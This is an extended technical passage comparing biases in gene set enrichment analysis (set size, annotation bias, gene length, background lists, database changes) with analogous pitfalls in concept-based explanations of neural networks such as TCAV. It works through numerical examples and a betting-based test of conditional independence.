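Damian and Gorfine criticised the early version of GSEA in 2004 because its scores depend on set size. In the example that Maleki and colleagues retell, the unchanged set scored higher than the changed one because it was five times as large. The early formula gives a set of $m$ genes out of $N$ a maximum score of $\sqrt{m(N-m)}$. If the list has $10n$ genes, the changed set of $n$ genes reaches its maximum of $3n$, while the unchanged set of $5n$ genes scores $4n$ out of a possible $5n$.

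In *Reply to "Statistical concerns about the GSEA procedure"*, Mootha, Daly and colleagues (2004) agreed that set size affects the score and defended this. They wrote that the score measures statistical evidence, and that 100 measurements can provide more evidence than five even if the individual genes rank lower. They also compared the score with the standard score in genetic linkage studies, which measures significance instead of effect size.

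This is a fair defence of a significance score, but it has two weaknesses. First, correlated genes don't keep adding evidence. At a correlation of 0.05, even thousands of them provide no more evidence than 20 independent genes. Second, researchers read the top of the ranking as a list of the most important pathways, which is a claim about effect size. Newton and colleagues show that under a simple model with independent genes, an enriched set's expected z-score grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. They suggest ranking sets by $z/\sqrt{m}$, but note that this doesn't control errors and that small sets get noisier values.

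The size of a pathway also depends on how finely a database divides biology into pathways. Suppose 10% of all genes are on the list of changed genes. A pathway of 20 genes with 8 on the list has an overlap p-value of about 0.0004. If a database merges it with 80 neighbouring genes, 8 of which are on the list, the combined pathway has 16 of its 100 genes on the list and a p-value of about 0.04.

*On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* describes a study by Karp and colleagues that compared six equivalent pathways in two databases, KEGG and EcoCyc. The KEGG versions were larger and needed up to twice as many significant genes to reach the same p-value. Pathway size could affect the results more than the choice of statistical correction. The review suggests limiting sets to a range such as 10 to 500 genes, but notes that small pathways produce long lists of results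 and need stricter corrections for multiple testing.

The effect of set size varies with the test. In one benchmark in the review, two self-contained tests gave significant results for every random set of more than 50 genes. Another benchmark found that one of these tests favoured smaller sets, but that benchmark included sets of nearly 2,000 genes, while the first stopped at 500.

### The size of a concept

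A concept's size can mean the number of photos, the number of units in a group, or how much the concept covers.

A concept stands out more from random sets when it has more photos. In the last-layer example from the previous section, a shift of 0.3 put the 50 striped photos about 2.1 standard deviations from the middle of the random sets. With $n$ photos the distance is $0.3\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.9 for 10 photos and 4.2 for 200. This happens even when the random sets are the same size, because their averages move closer together as $n$ grows while the shift for stripes stays the same. If one concept has 30 photos and another has 200, you can't tell which matters more by comparing their p-values.

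The photos may also be less varied than their number suggests. Ten pictures of the same striped shirt show only one object, much as Newton and colleagues' 48 measurements covered only 12 genes.

Deleting more units or features usually does more damage, as it did in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on Gemma. Comparison groups should therefore be the same size as the group being tested, but matching size may not be enough.

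Suppose the class score is a sum of contributions from the units, and each contribution varies around zero from photo to photo with standard deviation $\sigma$. Deleting $m$ units changes the score by the sum of their contributions, which has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{m\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]}$$

This is $10\sigma$ for 100 uncorrelated units and about $24\sigma$ for 100 units with a correlation of 0.05. Units that tend to be active together will therefore usually have a larger effect than a random group of the same size, whatever concept they represent.

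A broad concept can weaken the measured shift, as the division of pathways does. Suppose a zebra classifier responds to stripes but to no other texture, and a fifth of the photos in a "texture" set show stripes. The shift falls from 0.3 to 0.06, so the analyst would need 1,250 texture photos to get as clear a result as 50 striped photos give. The classifier may therefore respond strongly to stripes even if the test finds no significant effect for "texture", and a positive result may come from stripes alone.

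Averaging can also hide the parts of a broad concept. Yao criticizes methods that reduce a gene set to its average position for this reason, and instead matches each gene to the most similar gene in the other set. In a test with 50 pathways from one database, matching genes this way was significantly better than averaging at finding the equivalent set in another database for two of three ways of representing genes. A CAV computed as a difference of averages has the same weakness, because the average of stripes, dots and meshes may represent none of them well.

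### Coherence and random photos

A similar objection applies to the comparison with random concepts. Stripes might score higher than random sets simply because striped photos resemble one another.

To test this argument, suppose that in the last layer each photo's contribution to $c$, the number that determines the sign of the sensitivity, has a part that depends on the photo's theme and a part specific to that photo. Suppose also that themes account for a share $\rho$ of the total variance $\sigma^2$. The contributions of two photos with the same theme then have a correlation of $\rho$, and the average contribution of $n$ such photos has a variance across themes of $(\sigma^2/n)[1 + (n-1)\rho]$, compared with $\sigma^2/n$ for random sets.

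The first table in this section therefore applies to photos as well. If $\rho$ is 0.05 and each theme has 50 photos, 29% of themes picked without regard to zebras will be more extreme than 95% of random sets. With 500 photos per theme, the figure rises to 70%. The correlation may well be higher in practice, since a classifier is meant to score different kinds of image differently.

The 50 striped photos' shift of 0.3 has a p-value of about 0.03 against random sets. The averages of themed sets have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3.45/50} \approx 0.26$, so the p-value is about 0.25 against other themed sets.

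The objection is only partly right, because coherence alone doesn't make a set beat random sets. In the last layer, $c$ is the average zebra score of the concept photos, apart from a constant. Fifty nearly identical photos of teapots will not stand out if the network gives them a typical zebra score. If a set does stand out, its shared content shifts the score, so Newton and colleagues' defence of random sets has some force here too.

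Nearly every theme probably shifts the zebra score a little, and with enough photos even a tiny shift will be distinguishable from the random sets. The comparison then tests whether the concept has any effect, although it was meant to test whether the effect is unusually large.

Pfau and colleagues' permutation test has the same problem. Shuffling the labels of stripes, dots and zigzags produces mixed sets, which are less coherent than the original set of stripes.

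### Matched controls

A fairer test compares stripes with other coherent concepts. Each control set should have as many photos as the striped set, and its activations should be about as spread out around their average, because a tighter set gives a more stable CAV. A classifier should also separate the control photos from random ones about as accurately as it separates the striped photos, measured on held-out examples. Random concepts can't meet this last condition, because a classifier trained on two random groups does no better than guessing on new photos, whereas one trained to recognise stripes might be right 95% of the time.

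The analyst can then rank stripes among the controls and compute a p-value with the same formula as for random sets. With 40 control concepts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/41, or about 0.024.

None of the TCAV studies described so far matches its controls in all these ways. Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs contrast stripes with other coherent concepts, but they use the contrast to find the direction, not to judge whether its score is unusual. In genomics, the orphan gene study comes closer. It compares its transcripts with controls matched on expression level and on how often the instrument detects them, and repeats the comparison with 20 separate control sets.

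Tiwari and colleagues also used a partly matched control, consisting of the features that ranked high for the truth probe alone. The shared features beat this control by much less than they beat random features.

Matching on accuracy can make the test too strict. A network may represent stripes clearly because it uses them to recognise zebras, and it may also use the controls that it represents equally clearly. But Ravichander and colleagues' results on verb tense show that a network can represent a useless property clearly too, so it's worth reporting the comparison with and without matching.

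Choosing irrelevant controls also requires a guess, because a control that looks irrelevant may not be. The laughter signature in breast cancer was one example, and texture in the shark photos may be another. Photos of teapots are mostly taken indoors, and an indoor background may well lower a zebra score.

An analyst can avoid the guess by drawing controls from a broad catalogue of concepts without judging their relevance. The null hypothesis is then that stripes are no more extreme than comparable concepts in the catalogue. Relevant concepts among the controls make this hypothesis harder to reject. If 4 of 40 controls are at least as extreme as stripes, the p-value is 5/41, or about 0.12, even if the network relies on stripes and all 4 of those controls. The result also depends on the catalogue, since stripes may stand out among kitchen objects but not among animal coats.

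## How the choice and labelling of a set biases the result

A concept is in a catalogue because someone thought of it and collected or labelled examples. Gene set databases are also selective, because they mostly cover what biologists have already studied and published. Genomics researchers have measured several biases that result from this selection, and each has a counterpart in concept tests.

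### Much-studied genes and ready-made concepts

A gene that many laboratories have studied collects many annotations. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured how unequally annotations are spread across genes, using the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when every gene has the same number of annotations and approaches 1 when one gene has them all. For human genes in the Gene Ontology, the coefficient rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, while the number of annotations grew almost sixfold. The calculation leaves out genes with no annotations, so the true inequality is higher.

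Haynes and colleagues attribute bias in gene annotation to a feedback loop. A researcher measures thousands of genes, looks for enriched sets and follows up the genes in those sets. Publishing the results then adds annotations to the same genes. Genes without annotations drop out at the start.

The evidence for the loop is partly indirect. Across about 100 human conditions, the number of papers linking a gene to a disease was unrelated to how strongly the gene's expression changed (a rank correlation of −0.003). The number of papers correlated with the gene's number of annotations, but only weakly (0.11). Researchers can also have good reasons to study a gene whose expression doesn't change, such as BRCA1, whose mutations raise the risk of breast cancer.

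Some genes are annotated far more than others. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* reports that one growth factor gene belongs to over 1,000 Gene Ontology sets and another gene to 2, while 611 protein-coding genes have no annotation at all.

Concept tests are biased towards concepts that are easy to photograph or already labelled. Anyone can collect photos of stripes in minutes, but finding photos of animals about to run would take much longer. Existing labels also reflect what their makers cared about. Nicolson and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier with a dataset in which experts had labelled only clinical concepts, 12 in all, such as irregular streaks. To check whether the classifier also relied on artefacts of the photography, they had to label three more concepts by hand: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

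### Genes with many functions, photos with many concepts

Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, ranked genes roughly by how many Gene Ontology categories each belongs to. They then used this single ranking to predict the members of 10,127 categories. Averaged across categories, the probability that a member ranked above a non-member was 0.90, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking.

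They point out that this is circular, because they built the list from the categories. But real data contain a similar ranking. In a network of protein interactions, an algorithm that predicts a gene's functions from its partners scored 0.70. Ranking genes by their number of partners, regardless of which genes those were, scored 0.63, about two-thirds of the way from chance to the algorithm's result. Pavlidis and Gillis (2012), in *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, call such predictions correct but generic, since a gene with many functions is more likely to have any given function.

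Multifunctional genes, which belong to many sets, can also bias an overlap test. Suppose 10% of all genes are on the list of changed genes, and a set of 20 genes has 4 of them, which gives a p-value of about 0.13. A fifth listed gene would lower the p-value to about 0.04. If that gene belongs to 1,000 sets, it can push many of them below 0.05, whether or not they are related to the disease. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* describes a remedy by Ballouz and colleagues, who repeat the analysis without the most multifunctional genes and look for sets that remain enriched.

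A photo of a striped shirt also shows cotton, a collar and perhaps the colour red, and a concept activation vector (CAV) meant to represent stripes can capture any of these. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled when it also separates examples of a second concept from images without that concept. They studied this with Elements, a set of artificial images containing shapes of various colours and textures. They trained one network on images where every combination was equally likely, a second on images where only triangles could be red, and a third on images where red and triangles always occurred together.

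The cosine similarity between two concept activation vectors (CAVs) is 1 if their directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The CAVs for red and triangle showed no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept. Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarities, so the CAV for red also represented "not blue" and "not green".

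Nicolson and colleagues then tested the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the first network, only stripes and triangle had high TCAV scores across several layers, but in the second, red did too. They consider red's high scores misleading because the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, and so probably doesn't use red.

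The network's perfect accuracy, which includes triangles of other colours, shows that it doesn't need red to recognise a triangle, but it may still use red when it is present. Every red shape in its training images was a triangle, so the network may have learned to treat red as extra evidence of one. Testing it on red squares, which it never saw in training, would help to show whether it did.

### Long genes and easily learned concepts

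RNA sequencing estimates a gene's expression by counting the RNA fragments, called reads, that match it. At the same level of expression, a long gene produces more reads than a short one, so a change in its expression is easier to detect. Suppose one gene is ten times as long as another, and the expression of both doubles. The short gene's count rises from 10 to 20, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors. The long gene's count rises from 100 to 200, a difference of about 5.8 standard errors.

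A set of long genes will therefore tend to look enriched. Young, Wakefield and colleagues (2010), in *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq*, correct for this with a method called GOseq:

1. Test each gene for a change in expression, and give it a 1 if it is significant and a 0 if not.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these values against gene length, with the constraint that the curve never falls. The curve estimates how likely a gene of a given length is to make the list.
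3. Draw many random lists, each as long as the real one, giving each gene a chance of selection in proportion to its height on the curve. The set's p-value is the share of random lists that contain at least as many of its genes as the real list does.

Step 3 is slow, so the software can replace it with an approximation, the Wallenius distribution. This extends the hypergeometric distribution by allowing genes inside the set to have different odds of being selected than genes outside it.

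Suppose half of all genes are long and half are short, and that 30% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones are on the list. A set of 100 long genes has 30 on the list. The expected number is 20 under the ordinary overlap test, which gives a p-value of about 0.01, and about 29 under GOseq, which gives a p-value close to 0.5.

Young and colleagues applied the ordinary test and GOseq to prostate cancer cells treated with a hormone. Eight of the ordinary test's top 25 categories were not in GOseq's top 25. "Membrane" fell from 16th to 702nd, while "translational elongation", a category of very short genes, rose from 92nd to 8th. To check which ranking was better, they used liver and kidney samples that also had microarray data, which show no length bias. GOseq agreed more closely with the microarray results, though the evidence was only suggestive (p = 0.067). *Functional Enrichment Analysis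 of Regulatory Elements* notes that newer ways of processing the reads reduce the bias.

In a concept test, a concept that a linear classifier learns easily is the counterpart of a long gene, since its CAV is usually more stable. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that the concepts in probe datasets are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. If a network recognises bedrooms more reliably than it represents pillows, it is doubtful that pillows explain how it recognises bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. This avoids explanations built on poor CAVs, but it limits the search to the concepts that are easiest to find, a problem that also arose with well-annotated genes.

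In the melanoma study, CAVs for clinical concepts trained against random images were only 50–65% accurate, compared with 80–90% for the photographic artefacts. Yet many of the artefacts were not significant, while many clinical concepts had high scores across several layers, so accuracy doesn't determine the result on its own. It did seem to matter when Nicolson and colleagues added flipped copies of the artefact photos, since the CAVs became more accurate and were significant in more layers.

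An analyst could adapt GOseq to concepts by testing a large catalogue of them, recording which are significant, and fitting a curve that shows how the proportion of significant concepts varies with the accuracy of their classifiers. If 60% of concepts whose classifiers are 95% accurate are significant, a significant result for stripes at that accuracy is unremarkable.

The number of reads for a gene depends on both its length and its expression level. Length is a technical nuisance, but expression level is partly biology, so Young and colleagues let GOseq users decide whether to correct for it. Similarly, correcting for accuracy, like matching controls on accuracy, can hide a concept that the network represents clearly because it relies on that concept.

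### The background list

The overlap test compares a set with a background list of genes that could have been on the list of changed genes. A cell uses only some of its genes, so a list of all human genes is usually the wrong background. Genes that the instrument can't detect in a tissue can't appear on the list of changed genes, and including them in the background makes every set of detectable genes look enriched.

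Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, analysed liver cells in which 15,635 of 39,297 annotated genes were detectable and 3,472 had changed. Imagine a set of 100 genes, all detectable, of which 22 have changed. This is just what chance would produce:

| Background | Genes | Expected overlap | p-value for 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
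| Detectable genes | 15,635 | 22.2 | About 0.56 |
| All annotated genes | 39,297 | 8.8 | About 0.00005 |

Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015), in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data*, give three reasons why the detectable genes are not a fair sample of the genome. Instruments cover some kinds of genes more than others, they detect some genes less reliably, and each tissue uses a different set of genes. Timmons and colleagues criticise a study of muscle after bed rest that found changes in metabolism and protein pathways. Muscle is rich in genes from these pathways anyway, so almost any list of muscle genes would have given this result. Because the pathways were plausible, the result seemed to confirm that the list of changed genes was sound.

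The mistake is common. In a random sample of articles from 2019, Wijesooriya and colleagues found a suitable background described for only 8 of 197 overlap analyses. Many of the other articles didn't mention the background, so a few may have used a suitable one. Across seven datasets, they found that an average of 44% of the sets identified with either the right or the wrong background were identified with both. In one example, Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026), in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, found 207 significant pathways with the right background and a further 601 with the wrong one.

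A background restricted to detected genes can still be biased. *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research* compared the detectable genes from three sequencing studies of human muscle and found that each list had different biases, only some of which reflected the biology of muscle.

### One set of stripes, two random pools

In a concept test, the pool that the random images come from corresponds to the background list, and the choice of pool can reverse the result.

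Suppose the last layer of a network has one unit that is 1 if a photo shows stripes and 0 otherwise, and another that is 1 if it shows an animal and 0 otherwise. The zebra score is 2 × stripes + 4 × animal. The analyst's striped photos mostly show shirts and awnings, and the analyst can take random images from either everyday photos or wildlife photos.

| Photos | With stripes | With animals | Average zebra score |
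|---|---|---|---|
| Striped set | 100% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Everyday pool | 5% | 20% | 0.9 |
| Wildlife pool | 5% | 100% | 4.1 |

If the CAV is the difference between two average activations, the CAV trained against everyday photos is (1 − 0.05, 0.1 − 0.2) = (0.95, −0.1). Every zebra photo then has a sensitivity of 2 × 0.95 − 4 × 0.1 = 1.5, so the TCAV score is 1. Against wildlife photos, the CAV is (0.95, −0.9), the sensitivity is 1.9 − 3.6 = −1.7, and the score is 0.

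With batches of 50 images, nearly every run agrees with these averages, so both results are highly significant. Ranking the striped photos among random sets from the same pool doesn't help either. If stripes and animals occur independently in the everyday pool, the striped set's average zebra score is more than six standard deviations from the middle of the random sets' averages. In the wildlife pool, it is even further away.

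The network is the same in both cases, and adding stripes to a photo always raises its zebra score by 2. The wildlife result is negative because the second CAV points away from animals as well as towards stripes. A pool with animals in 10% of its photos would give a sensitivity of 1.9, but the analyst has to suspect that animals matter in order to build one.

Nicolson and colleagues had a similar problem with melanoma. Random images gave such poor CAVs that they tried photos experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, and the scores looked sensible, with irregular features counting towards melanoma. But the CAVs for opposite concepts were now often the most similar pairs. For example, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular blood vessels, and zero or negative similarity with all the others.

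They suspect this is because the opposites shared a set of negative photos. A similarity of 0.11 is small, but sharing negatives can make CAVs more similar. If two CAVs are differences of averages and use the same negative photos, their similarity will be about 0.5 even when both "concepts" are random sets of the same size as the negative set. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither version of the clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores, although the scores agreed with medical knowledge.

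### The same label in another dataset, position or layer

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that different probe datasets led to very different explanations of the same model. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, Ramaswamy and colleagues also showed that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they are computed from two different probe datasets. A claim about "stripes" may therefore apply only to the stripes in the dataset used for the test.

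Datasets can differ in where a concept appears in the image, and this can change the result. Nicolson and colleagues measured how much weight a CAV gives to each position in an image network whose activations form a grid. When the probe photos showed a concept only on the left, the CAV gave most of its weight to the left. They then trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left". A CAV for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while one for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. An analyst whose photos happened to have stripes on the right might conclude that this network ignores stripes.

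Testing a different layer can also change the result. In a network trained on the Elements dataset, classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer, yet the concept "cross" counted towards a class in one layer and against the same class in another. In ResNet50, stripes seemed irrelevant to the tiger and leopard classes in the earlier layers but counted towards both in the penultimate layer.

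Nicolson and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Let $f$ be the part of the network between two layers, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the concept's CAVs in those layers. The two CAVs are equivalent if, for all activations $a$,

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

They prove that a smooth $f$ can satisfy this only if it is the sum of a linear function and a periodic function with period $v_1$. Real networks are unlikely to have this form, so testing the same concept in two layers probably means testing two different directions.

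To see how often this matters, they scored agreement between layers as

$$|2(p - 0.5)|$$

where $p$ is the share of layers in which the concept scores above the average random CAV. The result is 1 if all the layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 16 concepts and 6 classes in ResNet50. For comparison, coin tosses in six layers would average 0.31. Most conclusions therefore don't depend much on the layer, but agreement was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the combinations in Elements and 14% of those in ResNet50. Someone who tests only one layer can't tell whether theirs is one of these.

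### When the database changes

A gene set can also keep its name while its members change. In *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018) tested lists of changed genes from studies of 92 diseases against versions of the Gene Ontology from 2004 to 2015. They measured agreement with the 2015 results as the number of categories in both sets of results divided by the number in either. With annotations from before 2010, the median agreement was 0.1 or less.

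In the influenza example, the category for infected cells' response to interferon-gamma, a signalling protein, contained only 15 genes until 2011, and 2 of these were among the 967 in the influenza list. In 2012 the category grew to 87 genes and became statistically significant. An analyst in 2010 would therefore have found no evidence for a response that biologists had known about since 1981.

Other researchers found more stability. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of 2,500 human gene lists in which the results for half the lists stayed stable over time. In another study, results were surprisingly stable when a closely related category counted as a match. Tomczak and colleagues' measure treats a near-synonym as a complete miss, which probably explains part of the disagreement. The review also cites evidence that newer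 versions perform better on test cases, so some of the instability reflects improvement.

*Eight quick tips for using the reactome knowledgebase* says that Reactome's quarterly updates can affect results, and recommends recording the release number. Bora and colleagues point out that MSigDB's copy of the pathway database KEGG dates from 2010. They also mention that 14.4% of the gene names on an instrument released in 2016 had changed eight years later, so analysis software would no longer recognise those genes.

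Concept sets also change over time. A search engine will return different photos for "stripes" next year, and a dataset's maintainers may relabel its images. To let others repeat the test, the analyst needs to publish the photos themselves, from both the concept set and the random pool.

### Concept sets made by language models

A concept set for a language model usually consists of texts, which another language model can write. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues gave a language model a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and had it write questions and pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The model under study answered the questions under both kinds of instruction, and another language model judged how strongly each answer showed the trait. The direction for the trait was the difference between the average activations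 for the two groups of answers.

Generating texts with a language model removes the shortage of examples, but the texts can share features that nobody asked for. Suppose a model writes honest answers that average 40 words and deceptive ones that average 60, with a standard deviation of 10 words in each group. A classifier that uses only length, with a boundary at 50 words, will be right 84% of the time. It will do as well on more texts from the same model, because they have the same difference in length, so the problem will go unnoticed until it is tested on honest and deceptive texts of equal length, where its accuracy will drop to 50%.

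Random labelling errors are less serious than systematic ones. If a language model mislabels a random 10% of the texts in each of two equally large groups, the difference between the groups' averages shrinks to 80% of its true size but keeps its direction. Systematic errors change the direction. For example, if the labeller marks every text with a swear word as hostile, the "hostility" direction will partly represent swearing.

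Genomics has long used automatic labels. According to Tomczak and colleagues, automated methods had assigned 57% of human gene annotations in January 2015 without a curator's judgement. The Gene Ontology marks these automatic annotations with a code so that analysts can leave them out, as Haynes and colleagues did in most of their analysis. Concept datasets could similarly record whether a person or a model wrote and labelled each example. Even with the automatic annotations included, annotation was still uneven across genes, and 27% of human genes had 69% of the annotations.

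Researchers now also ask language models what a group of genes does, and *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* proposes a way to check the answers. The method represents genes and descriptions of functions as points in a space, then tests whether the set's genes lie closer to the proposed function than other genes do, and closer to it than to other functions. A similar check could show whether texts written to illustrate honesty are closer to "honesty" than to "politeness" or "formality". It would catch texts about the wrong subject, but perhaps not a difference in length.

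### Concepts that nobody listed

A test gives direct evidence only about the concepts in the catalogue. If a zebra classifier relies mostly on the upright mane, and the analyst tests only stripes, dots and meshes, stripes may well rank first. This result supports the claim that stripes matter more than dots and meshes, but not the claim that they are the main reason for the label. If none of the three is significant, the network may still depend on another concept that a person would recognise immediately.

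In genomics, the missing items differ systematically from the rest. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, found that many genes implicated in cancer are poorly studied, so an analysis based on annotations will probably miss them. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that understudied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger and active in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to investigate. Missing concepts probably share traits too, such as being hard to name, hard to photograph or easy to overlook, like a faint texture left by a camera.

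Some of these gaps are worth filling. Haynes and colleagues describe PTK7, a gene whose role was not well understood when their group linked it to lung cancer from expression data, without regard to annotations. A drug that targets PTK7 shrank tumours in preclinical studies and completed an early clinical trial.

An analyst can at least estimate how much of the zebra score the catalogue leaves unexplained. One way is to measure each photo's activations along the CAVs of, say, 40 concepts, fit a linear model that predicts the score from these 40 numbers, and check its predictions on new photos. Forty random directions provide a baseline, since they will also predict the score to some extent. If the concepts account for 30% of the variation in the score, the other 70% must come from information that isn't in the 40 numbers, or from listed concepts that the network uses in ways a linear model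 can't capture. Measurement error would explain some of the remainder in a study of patients, but not here, because a network normally gives the same score every time it processes the same photo.

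## Correlated concepts and tests of conditional independence

People often photograph huskies and other thick-furred dogs in snow. If a classifier's "husky" label depends on fur, the label will be more common in snowy photos even if the classifier ignores snow. A test on snow alone will find that snow matters. Ranking snow among matched controls doesn't help, because snow may outrank them all through its correlation with fur. The analyst has to compare photos with and without snow among dogs with the same kind of fur.

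### Snow and fur

Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 photos of dogs as follows:

| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Thick fur | 240 of 300 are "husky" (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Short fur | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| All dogs | 250 of 400 (62.5%) | 130 of 600 (22%) |

A marginal test ignores fur and compares the percentages in the last row. They differ by about 13 standard errors, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the label is independent of snow. A conditional test compares the percentages within each of the first two rows, where they are identical, and doesn't reject. Its null hypothesis is conditional independence, which means that snow tells nothing more about the label once fur is known:

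$$P(\text{husky} \mid \text{snow, fur}) = P(\text{husky} \mid \text{fur})$$

Venet and colleagues had a similar aim when they adjusted gene expression for proliferation.

Conditioning can also reveal an association that a marginal test misses, so neither test is just a stricter version of the other. Suppose snow raises the share of "husky" labels from 60% to 80% in photos showing thick fur and from 10% to 30% in photos showing short fur. If 20% of photos with snow and 60% of photos without snow show thick fur, the overall share of "husky" labels is 40% with or without snow.

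### Three null hypotheses about a concept

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, apply this distinction to concept tests. They study image classifiers in which an encoder turns a photo into a list of numbers $H$, called an embedding, and a classifier $g$ turns the embedding into a class score $\hat Y = g(H)$. Each concept $j$ has a direction $c_j$ in the embedding space. This direction can be a CAV, or a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, can compute it from a word alone, such as "snow". The amount of concept $j$ in a photo is the dot product $Z_j = c_j \cdot H$.

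Teneggi and Sulam define three null hypotheses:

- **Global:** across all photos, the class score is independent of the concept, $\hat Y \perp Z_j$.
- **Global conditional:** across all photos, the class score is independent of the concept once the other concepts are known, $\hat Y \perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j}$.
- **Local conditional:** for one particular photo, matching its amount of the concept makes no difference to the distribution of class scores, given that some other concepts already match.

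To test the local null for a photo of a thick-furred dog in snow, an analyst compares the photos that match it on fur with those that match it on both fur and snow. In both groups, 80% of photos get the "husky" label, so the null hypothesis is true. If the analyst didn't match on fur, the null would be false, because 38% of all photos get the label, compared with 62.5% of the snowy ones.

Independence differs from the zero sensitivity that TCAV tests for. If the classifier is linear and its weights are perpendicular to the snow direction, a small step towards snow leaves the class score unchanged, but the score may still depend statistically on the amount of snow. For example, suppose the embeddings are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere with radius 1 in three dimensions. The three axes are perpendicular, but if one coordinate is 0.9, the other two must lie between −0.44 and 0.44.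 Teneggi and Sulam prove that a concept can also be independent of the score without being perpendicular to the weights. TCAV and an independence test can therefore give different results and both be correct.

### Testing by betting

To test these hypotheses, Teneggi and Sulam use a method in which an imaginary bettor gambles against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the bettor stakes a share $v_t$ of this wealth before seeing the next data, which then determine a payoff $\kappa_t$ between −1 and 1:

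$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,(1 + v_t\,\kappa_t)$$

The test rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth $K_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% level.

For the global null, each round takes two photos and swaps their amounts of snow. If the husky score is independent of snow, the swapped combinations are just as plausible as the real ones. The bettor uses the earlier photos to build a function $\rho$ that is high for combinations of score and snow that are more common in real photos than chance would produce. The payoff is

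$$\kappa_t = \tanh\bigl(\rho(\text{real}) - \rho(\text{swapped})\bigr)$$

where each $\rho$ term adds the values for both photos, and tanh squeezes the difference into the range from −1 to 1. If the null hypothesis is true, a difference of any size is as likely to be negative as positive, so the payoff averages zero. If it is false and $\rho$ is a good guide, the payoffs are usually positive and the wealth grows.

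Suppose the bettor always stakes half the wealth. With a payoff of 0.4 in every round, the wealth grows by 20% each time and passes 20 in round 17. With a payoff of 0.1, the wealth doesn't pass 20 until round 62. Stronger dependence therefore usually leads to earlier rejection.

The analyst may look at the wealth after every round and stop at any time. This isn't valid with an ordinary p-value, because someone who recalculates it after every photo and stops at the first value below 0.05 will eventually reject almost any true null hypothesis. In the betting game, the expected wealth under the null stays at 1, and no stopping rule can raise it. If more than 5% of bettors reached a wealth of 20 and stopped there, the average would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, because nobody's wealth can fall below zero. So at most 5% reach it, however long they play. This is called Ville's inequality.

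The sampling unit is the photo, whereas in the t-test for TCAV scores it is a repeated run on the same photos. But the concept direction stays fixed, so a rejection applies only to the direction for "snow" obtained from one text encoder or one set of snowy photos.

Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by how quickly the test rejects the null hypothesis, although they have no statistical guarantees for the rejection times. The ranking reflects how easy the dependence is to detect, not the size of the effect.

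### Redrawing a concept's value

To test the conditional null, the test replaces a photo's amount of snow with a random draw from the distribution of snow among photos with the same amounts of all the other concepts. Swapping snow between two photos doesn't work, because the photos may show different kinds of fur. In the dog example, a photo of a thick-furred dog would get snow 75% of the time. If snow adds no information about the model's output beyond what fur provides, the redrawn data have the same distribution as the real data, and the bettor can't profit.

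This distribution is rarely known, so Teneggi and Sulam estimate it from a set of reference photos:

1. Give each reference photo a weight that falls as its other concept values get further from those of the photo under test.
2. Pick a reference photo at random according to these weights.
3. Take its amount of snow and add a little Gaussian noise.

They control how quickly the weights $w_i$ fall by fixing the effective number of reference photos,

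$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

at 2,000. A higher number makes the estimate less noisy but the matching looser. Imagenette, one of their datasets, has only 9,469 training photos, so 2,000 is about a fifth of them and must include many poor matches.

Loose matching can cause false rejections. Suppose that 80% of the draws come from photos with matching fur and 20% from all photos. For thick-furred photos, the draws then have snow 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40% = 68% of the time, whereas 75% of real thick-furred photos have it. The bettor can profit from this difference even though snow adds no information beyond fur.

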